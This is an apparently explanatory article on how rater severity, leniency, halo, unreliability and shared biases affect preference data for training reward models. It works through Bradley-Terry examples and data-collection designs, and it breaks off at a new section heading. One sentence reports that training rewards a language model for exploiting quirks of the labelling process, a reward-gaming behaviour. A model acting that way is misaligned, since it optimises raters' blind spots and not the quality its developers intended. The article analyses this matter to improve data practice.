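# Modelling rater severity, leniency and halo effects in preference data for reward models

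## What raters record and how their judgements vary

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number for how good the response is. Developers use that number to train chatbots and other language models, in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model learns from the judgements of paid annotators or product users, who read responses and record which they think is better. AI systems now make a growing share of these judgements. A rater is any person or AI system whose judgement enters the data, and an annotator is a human rater.

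Some raters mark harshly, some rarely use the ends of a scale, and some prefer short answers. Examination boards have long dealt with such differences in essay marking and have statistical models for them. The usual way of training a reward model treats all the judgements as if one typical person had made them.

### From judgements to a reward

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out the classic form of the pipeline in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. To build InstructGPT, a forerunner of OpenAI's ChatGPT, they hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. The contractors wrote example answers, on which the team fine-tuned GPT-3. A contractor then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking gave between 6 and 36 comparisons for training the reward model.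 The contractors also scored overall quality from 1 to 7 and ticked boxes for faults such as invented facts, but the reward model's training objective did not include those scores.

Other projects record judgements differently. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes five-point scales that run from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", eight-point scales with no tie, and plain thumbs up or down. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of the accompanying course that almost everyone reduces the judgements to a chosen and a rejected response before training and keeps any ratings separately.

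The examples below all use one pair of answers, from Lambert's *Lecture 2*, to a request for one sentence on why the sky is blue. Most raters would choose Response A, which names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. Response B attributes the colour to light interacting with the atmosphere "and stuff", and adds that it is basically just physics.

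The reward model gives each response a score, r(A) and r(B). The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons, turns the two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training then adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For one comparison the quantity to minimise, the loss, is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

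If the current scores are 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B, the gap is 1 and the model gives A a 73% chance of winning. The loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A. If the rater chose B, the sign of the gap is reversed and the loss is 1.31. The gradient on each score is also larger when the rater chose B, because its size equals the probability the model gave to the option the rater didn't choose, which is 0.73 for A and 0.27 for B. The gradients cancel out when 73% of raters choose A.

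When many raters have judged a pair, the fitted score gap equals the log odds of their choices. Eight votes out of ten for A give a gap of 1.39, and six out of ten give 0.41. A real reward model scores all responses with one network and seldom gets many votes on one pair, so votes on similar pairs also affect each fitted gap. The fit depends only on gaps, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, and Ouyang and colleagues had to fix the zero point by hand.

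In the last step, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The algorithm maximises the average reward minus a penalty, which is β times the divergence between the language model's current output probabilities and its initial ones. Without the penalty, the language model could start producing strange text that happens to score well. The trade-off between reward and penalty depends on the size of the reward gaps as well as the order of the responses. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, a method for calibrating scores to individual raters, likewise notes that training algorithms in general use the numerical values of rewards rather than their ranks.

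Raj notes that the standard reward model objective drops the annotator's index, so it fits one average to people who compress a 0–100 scale and people who stretch it. Lambert's three lines of training code take only the chosen and rejected responses as inputs. Annotators' identities are also sometimes lost before the reward model is trained. The pipeline in Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) includes a step that merges several annotators' judgements of the same output, for instance by majority vote.

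A practical reason for the omission is that the language model needs one score per response during training, when no rater is present to whom the score could belong. A pooled loss provides that single score. Pooling also seemed to work for new raters. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the new group's choices, against 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. The drop is small, but all these contractors had passed the same screening and worked from the same instructions, so a more mixed pool might well show a larger one.

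### The ways in which raters differ

The names for rater effects come mostly from performance appraisal, where supervisors rate staff. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980), in *Rating the Ratings*, trace "halo" to work by Thorndike in 1920, "lenient" to Kneeland in 1929 and "severe" to Ford in 1931. They also found that researchers used the terms inconsistently, with four ways of computing halo and three of computing leniency in about twenty articles from the 1970s. Researchers in educational measurement later took up the subject for essay marking and other tests that need human judges. Myford and Wolfe (2003), in *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement*, catalogued three-quarters of a century of this research. They used the many-facet Rasch model, which gives each rater a separate severity. Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement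 (MFRM)* says the model treats the rater as an independent expert and not a "scoring machine".

The two answers about the sky can help clarify these terms, which have been used loosely. Suppose most raters give A a 6 and B a 3 on a scale from 1 to 7.

Severity is a tendity to give lower scores than other raters give to responses of the same quality. For example, a severe rater might give response A a 5 and response B a 2, and a lenient rater might give them a 7 and a 4. Both still prefer A, and a constant shift like this cancels when one rater compares two responses. Some older studies instead called raters lenient whenever their average score was above the middle of the scale, which would label every rater lenient when the responses were good.

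Centrality is a tendency to keep to the middle of the scale. A rater with this habit gives A a 5 and B a 4, so a clear difference looks slight. The opposite habit, extremity, produces a 7 and a 1. Saal and colleagues warn against confusing centrality with a narrow range in general. A rater who gives a 7 and a 6 also understates the difference, but at the top of the scale.

Halo appears only when raters score several attributes. Suppose response A is accurate but a little technical, and response B is vague but easy to read. A careful rater might give A a 6 for accuracy and a 4 for ease of reading, and give B a 3 and a 6. A rater under a halo effect who thinks A is the better answer gives A 6 on both attributes and B 3 on both. Good responses are often good in several ways at once, so a high correlation between attributes does not prove halo, which is only the part of the correlation that the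 responses themselves do not explain.

Drift is a change over time in how a rater judges the same responses. For example, a rater who gave two answers 6 and 3 in January might give them 5 and 2 in June. In *Marker effects and examination reliability*, a study for the English examinations regulator, Baird, Hayes and colleagues (2013) use the term only for a clear trend, not for a marker's ups and downs from one occasion to the next. Besides changing in severity, a rater can become less careful or come to care more about length.

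An unreliable rater's choices depend only weakly on the difference in quality between two answers. For example, such a rater might pick A six times and B four when shown the same two answers ten times, with enough other work in between to forget them. Psychometric models represent this with a rater reliability parameter, which multiplies the quality gap in the Bradley-Terry formula. If the true gap is 1 in A's favour, a rater with a parameter of 2 picks A 88% of the time, and a rater with a parameter of 0.4 picks A 60% of the time.

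A single choice may not show whether a rater is unreliable or has a different taste from other raters. A rater who likes short, casual answers and finds talk of wavelengths tiresome will pick response B all ten times if asked ten times, and will pick the casual answer again for a question about tides. This rater disagrees with other raters but is consistent, whereas an unreliable rater would make different choices when shown the same pair again.

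All of these show up as differences between raters, or between one rater's judgements, but comparing raters cannot reveal a bias they all share. If every rater picks A because it is longer and contains an impressive term, they will agree perfectly, and they will also agree on other pairs where the answer with those features is wrong. Lambert lists length, formatting and flattery of the user among the biases that pass from preference data into models.

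### What averages out

The distinction between random error and a rater's constant habits is older than any of these terms. In 1890 Edgeworth's *Problems in Probabilities* treated examiners' disagreements like errors of observation in astronomy or physics. His best data were 400 English compositions, each marked by the same two examiners, with an average mark of 227. The typical difference between the two marks (the root of the mean squared difference) was 67. This included a constant gap of about 20 marks between the examiners, which he called a "personal equation". Without this gap, the typical difference was still 64, so most of the disagreement between these two examiners was scatter rather than severity.

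Averaging more ratings reduces random error. If each rating has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point, the mean of four ratings has a standard error of half a point, and the mean of sixteen has a standard error of a quarter of a point. Collecting more ratings from the same rater does not reduce that rater's constant bias. Averaging across many raters with different biases reduces the effect of each rater's bias, but the group's average bias remains.

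Edgeworth remarked that a constant difference between examiners does not change the order of the candidates, and so perhaps should not count. That holds for his compositions because both examiners marked all of them. In preference data, raters rarely all score every response. Suppose two raters agree and a third scores everything two points lower. Response A deserves a 6. A third answer, C, is correct but less complete and deserves a 5.

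| Who scores what | Mean for A | Mean for C |
|---|---|---|
| All three raters score both answers | 5.33 | 4.33 |
| Raters 1 and 3 score A; raters 1 and 2 score C | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Rater 3 alone scores A; rater 1 alone scores C | 4.00 | 5.00 |

The harsh rater lowers both means by two-thirds of a point when every rater scores every answer, so the order doesn't change. If raters are assigned unevenly, the better answer first loses its lead and then falls behind, even though no rater in the table judged carelessly.

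Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, re-analysed 15 trained raters' scores for news summaries from an OpenAI study of learning from human feedback. Most raters had close to average severity, but three were consistently lenient and three mostly severe. T5, a conventionally trained model, had the highest raw mean score of any model. After adjustment for severity and scale use, two models trained on human feedback ranked above it. The new ranking deserves some caution because Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish had to fit the rater model to each system's summaries separately, and scores from separate fits are not automatically on the same scale. They call the work a proof of concept. The severity estimates look firmer, since the same raters repeatedly came out lenient across the separate fits.

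Even random errors in pairwise choices do not average out completely. Suppose careful raters choose A over B 80% of the time, which gives a reward gap of 1.39. If half of the choices instead come from someone who guesses, A's share falls to 65% and the gap to 0.62. More data of the same kind would only make the estimate of 0.62 more precise. A still ranks above B, but the gap is less than half its original size. If guessing were spread evenly over all prompts, most gaps would shrink together, and a smaller β could largely compensate. If the guessers were assigned the medical questions, the language model would be rewarded less for good medical answers than for good answers elsewhere.

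Inconsistent annotators can also differ systematically from the rest. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the most inconsistent annotators from RLHF data. This flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. If those annotators had only been adding noise around the common view, the means should have stayed roughly the same. However, they may have held different views of harm as well as rating less consistently, so the result does not establish how much of the shift was error.

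Developers usually check a reward model by measuring pair accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the model ranks the chosen response higher. These comparisons normally come from the same raters as the training data, so the test cannot detect a systematic distortion shared by those raters, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) raises a related concern, calling it perilous to evaluate a model with the people who trained it, since training rewards the model for exploiting quirks of the labelling process. The same paper reports considerable disagreement even among labellers who understood the task similarly and were trying to be consistent, so better instructions alone are unlikely to remove the problem.

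A developer who kept the raters' identities could subtract an estimate of each rater's severity and give less weight to raters with low reliability. A stable preference is harder to deal with, because it is an error only under some views of what annotators are for. In Coyne's terms, annotators may be extending the designers' own judgement, supplying evidence about some fact, or exercising authority as representatives of the public, and a dissenting preference means something different in each role. The practical questions are therefore which of these effects can be estimated from a given set of judgements, and what to do with the estimates.

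## Which rater effects can be recovered from comparisons and which need ratings

One equation covers most of the differences between raters. Let r(x,y) stand for the latent quality of response y to prompt x, and f(x,y) for a list of the response's measurable features, such as its length or formality. Rater j's evaluation of the response is

u_j(x,y) = a_j r(x,y) + b_j + w_j·f(x,y) + random error

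Here a_j is the rater's reliability parameter. The offset b_j is negative for a severe rater and positive for a lenient one. The weights w_j represent the rater's own preferences, with one number per feature, and w_j·f(x,y) is the sum of each feature times its weight.

A rater who rates a response reports u_j, rounded to a point on the scale. A rater who compares two responses reports only which has the higher u_j, so the terms that are the same for both responses cancel.

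### Why severity cancels

When one rater judges both A and B, the difference between the two evaluations is

u_j(A) − u_j(B) = a_j [r(A) − r(B)] + w_j·[f(A) − f(B)] + difference in errors

The offset b_j appears in both evaluations, so it drops out. If the difference in errors follows a logistic curve, the probability that the rater prefers A is

P_j(A preferred to B) = σ(a_j [r(A) − r(B)] + w_j·[f(A) − f(B)])

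This is the Bradley-Terry model with a reliability and a set of preferences for each rater. Suppose A's quality is 1 point higher than B's. A rater with a reliability of 1 and no special preferences picks A 73% of the time, however harsh or generous they are. If the rater also gives casual language a weight of 2, and only B contains it, A's advantage becomes 1 − 2 = −1 and the rater picks A 27% of the time.

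In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone remarked that a judge in a generous mood will see two samples of handwriting as both a little better than usual. He treated this as part of the error. In 1978 Andrich, in *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling*, gave the judge's generosity its own parameter and showed that it subtracts out in a paired comparison. British examination boards adopted paired comparison partly for this reason. Their judges had previously decided whether a script was above, at or below a grade boundary, which depended on where each judge thought the boundary lay. Bramley (2007), in *Paired Comparison Methods*, explains that a judge's internal standard no longer matters when the judge only has to choose the better of two scripts. Linacre (1989), in *Rank Ordering and Rasch Measurement*, makes the same point about rankings and adds that people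 often collect them in order to remove severity.

Differences in severity cancel out of comparisons, but Bramley's judges must still share an idea of what makes a script better. Andrich likewise notes that a person's taste for a particular object affects all of that object's comparisons and does not cancel. He thought such tastes unlikely for test items, but they are much more likely for chatbot responses, which differ in tone, length and politics. Bramley suggests looking for judges who make many choices to which the fitted model gave a low probability. He reads these as a sign that the judge has a different conception of quality, although a careless judge would also make them.

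Severity cancels only when the rater simply picks one response. If the form allows ties, raters can differ in how large a gap they need before they prefer one response. Bramley describes this problem with the older boundary method, where a wide enough "same standard" category virtually guaranteed that the exam boards would look alike. Labels such as "slightly better" and "much better" have the same problem, because one rater's "much better" may be another's "better".

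For the Nvidia dataset *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) removed ties but let annotators answer that neither response was valid. Severe annotators will presumably give that answer more often, because it is an absolute judgement. The team discarded those answers, so severity could affect which comparisons entered the data, but not which response won.

Comparisons can also have a constant bias towards the first or second response. Annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. The team could not tell whether the order influenced the annotators or stronger models had written more of the second responses. Randomising the order would have separated the two explanations.

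### What ratings add

In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) treat a rating as a comparison between the response and an imaginary one at a neutral threshold. They use one threshold for everybody, whereas a model of severity gives each rater a separate one, as the many-facet Rasch model does. A severe rater has a high threshold, which affects every rating they give but no comparison they make between two real responses.

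Analysts can also remove severity from ratings without estimating it, as long as the same rater judged both responses. Suppose rater j passes a response with probability σ(r − t_j), where t_j is the rater's threshold, and passes exactly one of A and B. The odds that it was A are

e^(r(A) − t_j) / e^(r(B) − t_j) = e^(r(A) − r(B))

The threshold cancels, leaving the Bradley-Terry model. Andrich derived this for people agreeing or disagreeing with statements, and the algebra is the same for raters passing or failing responses.

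Comparisons also don't show how much of the scale a rater uses. One rater might put A three points above B, with random errors of about three points. Another might put A one point above B, with errors of about one point. Both will choose A equally often, because choices depend on the size of the gap relative to the error. The a_j estimated from comparisons is therefore a ratio of signal to noise, and only ratings can show that the second rater keeps to the middle of the scale. The table assumes that the raters have judged enough of the same responses.

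| Rater effect | Choices between two responses by one rater | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Cancels | Can be estimated relative to other raters |
| Centrality or extremity | Inseparable from random error | Can be estimated |
| Reliability | Can be estimated relative to other raters | Can be estimated |
| Rater-specific preference | Can be estimated relative to the group | Can be estimated relative to the group |
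| Halo | Needs a separate choice for each attribute | Needs a separate rating for each attribute |
| Shared bias | Cannot be estimated | Cannot be estimated |

Drift in severity leaves no trace in comparisons, while drift in reliability or preferences does.

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 experts to score Chinese paintings from 1 to 5 and also compare them in pairs. The 150 paintings fell into three categories, each judged by five experts. The experts' rankings agreed more closely when derived from comparisons than from ratings (Kendall's W of 0.795 against 0.697, where 1 is perfect agreement).

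Ties in the ratings are a likelier reason for this than the cancellation of severity, because each expert had only five scores to spread over 50 paintings. Severity can't be the main reason, since Kendall's W compares rankings and severity doesn't change how an expert's ratings rank the paintings, apart from the effects of rounding. The comparisons also involved many more judgements per painting, although their advantage remained when the team equalised the number.

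Zhao and colleagues could order the paintings from the comparisons alone, but they needed the ratings to determine what a score of 4 meant. They used paintings on which the experts' scores agreed as fixed points for converting the comparison results to the 1–5 scale.

### Pairs built across raters

Rater severity can distort preference pairs if a developer builds them from ratings without checking that the same rater scored both responses. Suppose response X has a quality of 5 and response Y a quality of 4, and a severe rater has an offset of −1.5 and a lenient rater an offset of +0.5. If the severe rater scores X and the lenient rater scores Y, X gets 3.5 and Y gets 4.5, so the pair wrongly records Y as the better response.

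| Who gave the scores | Score for X | Score for Y | Resulting pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe rater, both | 3.5 | 2.5 | X preferred |
| Lenient rater, both | 5.5 | 4.5 | X preferred |
| Severe rater for X, lenient rater for Y | 3.5 | 4.5 | Y preferred |

Neither rater thinks Y is better, but the last row enters the training data as a preference for Y. The difference across raters is r(X) − r(Y) + b_severe − b_lenient, or 1 − 1.5 − 0.5 = −1. The preference is reversed whenever the gap in severity favours the worse response and is larger than the gap in quality.

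Such reversals can be common. If raters' offsets follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point, and two raters drawn at random score the two responses, about 24% of pairs with a one-point quality gap will be ranked in the wrong order, even with no other error. Random assignment spreads these reversals across responses and mostly shrinks the learned reward gaps. But if severe raters scored most of one model's responses, the reward model would learn to give lower rewards to that model's style.

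Since 2017 the organisers of WMT, an annual machine-translation competition, have collected scores from 0 to 100 and converted them into pairs of a better and a worse translation. *COMET* (2020), an automatic system for scoring translations, includes a ranking model trained on these pairs. According to *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* (2022), WMT uses pairs when translations have fewer than 15 scores each. If different annotators gave those few scores, differences in their severity will not have averaged out.

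WMT keeps only pairs whose scores are at least 25 points apart, because smaller differences are ambiguous. This also removes reversals caused by small differences in rater severity, though not those caused by large ones. However, *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (2020) reports that a ranking model did well on single segments but less well on whole translation systems, and attributes this to the rule, which left only clear-cut cases for training.

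A more direct remedy is to standardise each annotator's scores by subtracting that annotator's mean and dividing by their standard deviation. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) describes this as WMT's practice for scoring translation systems. *MetricX-24* (2024), Google's translation metric, reports that standardising often helps with scores from non-experts, but not with those from a small group of professionals who follow a rubric. The method assumes that annotators saw responses of similar average quality. If one annotator received mostly poor responses, subtracting the mean would treat the responses' low quality as severity.

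*RATE* (2026), a project on matching papers to peer reviewers, has both kinds of pair in one benchmark. Reviewers rated their own familiarity with papers from 1 to 5. The benchmark has 1,185 pairs that compare one reviewer's ratings of two papers, so a reviewer's general tendency to rate themselves low cancels out. Another 214 pairs compare two reviewers' ratings of the same paper, so an expert who rates themselves modestly can rank below a confident novice.

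Reward-model pipelines vary more in how they produce comparisons. The InstructGPT contractors each ranked a whole set of responses to a prompt, so all the pairs from one ranking share a rater. *AIR* (2025), a study of how to build preference data, had an AI judge score four responses separately and then made pairs from the scores. Constant severity doesn't affect these pairs either, because the same judge gave all four scores.

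*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), the ratings dataset on which *HelpSteer2-Preference* builds, had at least three annotators rate both responses to a prompt, one after the other. Each annotator's severity would then cancel in the mean difference between the responses. However, the team kept only the three annotations that agreed best, and if these came from different people for the two responses, some severity would remain in the difference.

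*HelpSteer2-Preference* reports that pairs made from such ratings worked comparatively poorly for training Bradley-Terry models. It suggests that the coarse scale, rather than severity, may be the cause, and its data at least partly support this. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators who compared them directly still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases.

### Why pair accuracy cannot register a linear correction

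A natural way to test a correction for severity is to see whether the reward model predicts more choices correctly. For one common type of correction this test cannot succeed. Suppose a developer takes the finished reward model's score r and converts it to rater j's scale as α_j r + β_j, with α_j above zero. The gap between two responses becomes

(α_j r(A) + β_j) − (α_j r(B) + β_j) = α_j [r(A) − r(B)]

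Correcting for a rater with a positive α_j doesn't change the sign of the score difference between two responses, so the predicted winner stays the same. Raj proves this for PEBS and finds a pair accuracy of 0.6834 both with and without corrections for individual raters. A negative α_j would reverse a rater's ranking, but only one of Raj's 1,394 raters had a negative value.

Correcting for severity reduces squared error. If the reward model predicts 5 and 4 for the severe rater, who gave 3.5 and 2.5, each prediction has a squared error of 2.25. Subtracting 1.5 from both predictions brings the errors to zero, and the model ranks X first with or without the correction.

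The likelihood of the choices can also change, but only through the slope. Suppose the reward gap is 1 and an unreliable rater has a true slope of 0.4. The uncorrected model predicts that this rater will choose A 73% of the time, but the true figure is 60%. Its average loss is 0.71, which is worse than the 0.69 from always predicting 50%. Using the right slope lowers the loss to 0.67. Pair accuracy is 60% with either slope. Raj reports that raters with unusual offsets account for most of the improvement in likelihood on PRISM, a public dataset of preferences. An offset cannot produce that improvement when one rater judged both responses, so it must come from those raters' slopes.

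Pair accuracy can still improve if the developer corrects the data before training. Fixing reversed pairs or giving less weight to unreliable raters changes what the reward model learns, so it may rank responses differently. Adding a rater's feature preferences can also change the predicted winner.

### What the choices leave undetermined

Even unlimited comparisons do not determine every parameter in the model, because different sets of values can give the same probabilities. The analyst has to impose constraints to choose between them.

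As in the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, adding a constant to all the rewards does not change the probability of any comparison, and setting their average to zero fixes the constant. When raters compare only responses to the same prompt, there is a separate free constant for every prompt, as *HelpSteer2* points out. We then can't tell whether a response scoring 3 on a medical question is better than one scoring 2 on a poem. Setting the average to zero for each prompt fixes the scores but does not make them comparable across prompts. Comparing responses to different prompts would, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the theory allows this. Even with ratings, a constant shared by all the rewards remains free, because raising all the rewards and rating thresholds by the same amount does not change the probability of any rating.

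Multiplying all rewards by 2 and halving all reliabilities also leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Two raters with reliabilities of 2 and 0.5 and a reward gap of 1 behave exactly like raters with reliabilities of 1 and 0.25 and a gap of 2. Comparisons can therefore show that one rater is four times as reliable as the other, but not how reliable either is in absolute terms. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) fixes the scale by giving the rewards a root mean square of 1, though an analyst could instead fix the average reliability at 1. The penalty β in later training has to suit the chosen scale. An ordinary pooled reward model fixes the scale by setting every reliability to 1.

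If the model allows negative reliabilities, for raters who consistently choose the worse response, reversing the sign of every reward and every reliability also leaves the probabilities the same. In one solution, most raters are good and a few consistently choose the worse response. In the other, those few are treated as the good raters, and the worst responses get the highest rewards. Requiring all reliabilities to be positive removes this ambiguity but makes it impossible to detect raters who consistently choose the worse response. A rater known to be reliable, or a few comparisons with known answers, would also remove it.

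*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) starts all raters with equal trust and all rewards at zero, so the larger group sets the direction. The paper calls this "a majority rule rather than a correctness guarantee". In simulations with three reliable raters and one adversarial rater, the method found the right direction in all 200 runs. With one reliable rater and three adversarial ones, it found the wrong direction every time.

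### Why a shared preference looks like quality

Feature preferences bring in a further ambiguity, and it matters more than the others because it can change which response counts as better. Take any set of feature weights v, add v·f to the reward and subtract a_j v from each rater's own weights:

a_j [r + v·f] + [w_j − a_j v]·f = a_j r + w_j·f

Both versions give the same evaluations, so neither comparisons nor ratings can distinguish them. Suppose two raters, each with a reliability of 1, compare two answers, one of which is one unit longer. The first rater picks the longer answer 82% of the time and the second picks it 62% of the time, which correspond to totals of 1.5 and 0.5. Each row below fits these choices exactly.

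| Quality of long answer minus short answer | First rater's weight on length | Second rater's weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

In the top row, the long answer is better and the raters have opposite tastes in length. In the bottom row, the long answer is worse and both raters overvalue length. In every row, the first rater likes length more than the second by 1, and the choices determine only this difference.

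Analysts usually require the average weight to be zero, which selects the top row. This gives the model a unique solution, but it also defines the raters' average taste as part of quality. Similarly, setting the average severity offset to zero in ratings makes a harsh group of raters look like a neutral group that saw bad responses. A halo effect common to all raters also passes into the quality estimates. Models built to detect bias have the same problem. BARP, which Shejole and colleagues describe, gives each rater a bias for or against a group of items, but adding the same amount to every rater's bias and subtracting it from those items' scores leaves the predictions unchanged.

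High agreement among assessors does not show that they are judging the intended quality. *Comparative judgement in undergraduate mathematics* (2021) gives the example of assessors who all count the words in each answer, and who would therefore agree without measuring mathematical quality. Andrich accepted that scale values describe the impressions of the people who supplied them. He recommended comparing groups that differ systematically, because two random samples from one population should agree anyway. If doctors and laypeople rank medical answers differently, at least one group is judging by something other than medical accuracy, but even if they agree, they may share a bias.

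To separate a preference that all raters share from quality, a developer needs evidence from outside the judgements. For factual questions, the developer can check the answers. For length, the developer can pad some responses with text known to add nothing, and any increase in how often raters choose them is bias. For tone or politeness, there may be no such evidence, and the developer has to decide whether the shared preference is part of what the reward model should measure.

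## Collecting data so that rater effects can be estimated

A developer has to plan for rater effects before collecting any judgements, because later analysis cannot recover rater identities that nobody recorded or compare raters whose work had nothing in common. Most of the precautions take little effort. The exception is asking several people to judge the same response, which uses up judgements that could have gone to new prompts.

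### Records to keep

Each judgement needs a pseudonymous rater identifier that stays the same throughout the project. If a vendor issues new identifiers for every batch, one person will look like several. The record should also include the date and time. It should show which response the rater saw first, so that analysts can check for a bias towards either position.

It also helps to record which version of the instructions each rater was following. If new guidelines in March require raters to penalise padding, their choices will shift that month, and without a version number the shift will look like drift. The Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), a guide for language testers, suggests treating a retrained rater as two raters, one before the retraining and one after.

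Developers should also keep the raw judgements, because the ones that filtering removes are the best evidence of which raters are severe, careless or of a different opinion. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues filtered out outlying judgements and the most disputed pairs, which raised agreement (weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect) from 0.489 to 0.843. Some of that rise is automatic, because removing judgements that disagree raises agreement whatever caused the disagreement.

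### Random assignment

Suppose a developer sends hard medical prompts to doctors and everyday prompts to general annotators. The doctors' ratings average 4 and the general annotators' average 5. The doctors may be a point harsher, or the responses to the hard prompts may be a point worse, and any mixture of the two would explain the gap equally well. Collecting more ratings in the same way would not distinguish between these explanations.

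In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), one vendor's annotators rated strength of preference on the general, science and coding prompts, and often called a response "better". Another vendor's annotators rated the multilingual prompts and more often chose "slightly better". The vendors may have trained their annotators differently, or the multilingual prompts may have been easier, making the responses more alike. The team could not tell which, because no prompts went to both vendors.

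The remedy in the medical example is to give the doctors a random sample of the everyday prompts as well. The general annotators don't have to judge responses to any medical prompts. This assumes that doctors are as severe on everyday prompts as on medical ones.

Random assignment lets us estimate severity even when raters share no responses, because the responses each rater scores should then be equally good on average. Suppose both the quality of responses and the random error in ratings have a standard deviation of one point. If two raters score 50 random responses each, the difference between their averages estimates the difference in severity with a standard error of 0.28. If they score the same 50 responses, the standard error is 0.20. But assignment is often less random than it looks. Annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference*, for example, could skip tasks they felt unable to rate, which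 is a reason to record skips.

### Linking the raters

When raters score some of the same responses, we don't need to assume that they saw equally good responses. Suppose Raters 1 and 2 both score responses A, B and C, while Raters 3 and 4 both score D, E and F.

| Rater | Mean for A, B and C | Mean for D, E and F |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | – |
| 2 | 4 | – |
| 3 | – | 5 |
| 4 | – | 6 |

Rater 2 is one point more lenient than Rater 1, and Rater 4 is one point more lenient than Rater 3. But Raters 3 and 4 gave scores two points higher than Raters 1 and 2, either because they are more lenient or because they rated better responses, and the ratings fit both explanations equally well. Adding any number c to the quality of A, B and C, and subtracting c from the offsets of Raters 1 and 2, leaves every predicted rating the same.

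Now suppose Raters 1 and 3 also score a seventh response, G. Rater 1 gives it 3 and Rater 3 gives it 4. Rater 3 appears to be one point more lenient than Rater 1, so the other point of the gap is a difference in quality. If each rating has a random error of one point, the estimated difference in leniency has a standard error of 1.4 points with one shared response and 0.5 with eight.

Two raters can be placed on the same scale without rating any of the same responses, as long as a chain of shared responses connects them through other raters. The Council of Europe guide describes a writing test with 18 raters, one of whom re-marked two of the essays marked by each of the other 17. Without that rater, the others would have formed three unconnected groups.

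A large number of ratings does not guarantee linkage. In *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, a study of a British medical examination, all 142,030 marks formed one network, but the marks from only two consecutive sittings split into 19 separate pieces. Analysts should therefore check that the subset they plan to analyse, such as one language or one month, is linked. Facets, a program for many-facet Rasch models, checks this automatically, as Winsteps' *Subset connectedness* describes.

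### What different designs cost

Winsteps' *Judging Plans and Experimental Designs* compares three plans for 32 examinees who each wrote three essays, with 12 judges.

| Plan | Total ratings | Ratings per judge |
|---|---|---|
| Fully crossed: every judge scores every essay | 1,152 | 96 |
| Linked: judges overlap on part of the work | 180 | 15 |
| Single-rated: one judge scores each essay | 96 | 8 |

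If each rating has a random error of one point, an essay's mean score has a standard error of 0.29 in the fully crossed plan and at least 1 in the single-rated plan.

The single-rated plan can still place all the judges on one scale, because each examinee's three essays went to three different judges and the statistical model assumes each examinee has a single ability across all three. For preference data, the equivalent assumption would be that a chatbot is equally good at every kind of prompt, after allowing for the prompts' difficulty. This is doubtful if the chatbot is much better at writing code than poems.

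Raters can also form a chain. In *There's More to Groove than Bass in Electronic Dance Music*, each of 99 raters scored four pieces of music, sharing two with the previous rater and two with the next, and the last rater shared two with the first. This took 396 sets of ratings, compared with 19,602 for a fully crossed design. However, errors add up along a chain. If each score has a random error of one point, the standard error of the estimated difference in severity is about 1 point for neighbours and about 5 points for raters on opposite sides of the circle. If everyone had scored the same two pieces and two of their own, the total would still have been 396, and the standard error would have been 1 point for any two raters.

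DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat (2023), in *Many-Facet Rasch Designs*, recommend such a common set when most of the work gets only one rating. They found that the pattern of sharing made little difference when every examinee had two raters. Estimates were slightly more precise when each rater shared many examinees with two other raters than when each shared one examinee with each of many raters, so a chain in which neighbouring raters share many responses can work well.

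The amount of overlap needed also depends on how sparse the data are. Uto (2020), in *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model*, simulated two tests that shared some raters and tasks. With 100 examinees and every rater scoring everything, one common rater and two common tasks were enough to link them. When 80% of the possible ratings were missing, the tests needed about six common raters and tasks in total, or ten with 1,000 examinees. With 90% missing, they needed twelve. If some of the common raters and tasks had changed slightly between the tests, they needed one or two more.

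Preference data are usually much sparser than this. *HelpSteer3-Preference* had more than 6,400 annotators, but at most five judged each pair, so over 99.9% of the possible judgements are missing. Uto's numbers are probably too low for such a project. In *The Stabilizing Influences of Linking Set Size and Model–Data Fit*, Wind and Jones (2018) report that small linking sets harm estimates of raters more than estimates of examinees or tasks. A developer who wants to correct individual raters therefore needs more overlap than one who only wants to rank responses.

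### Anchors, repeats and ratings

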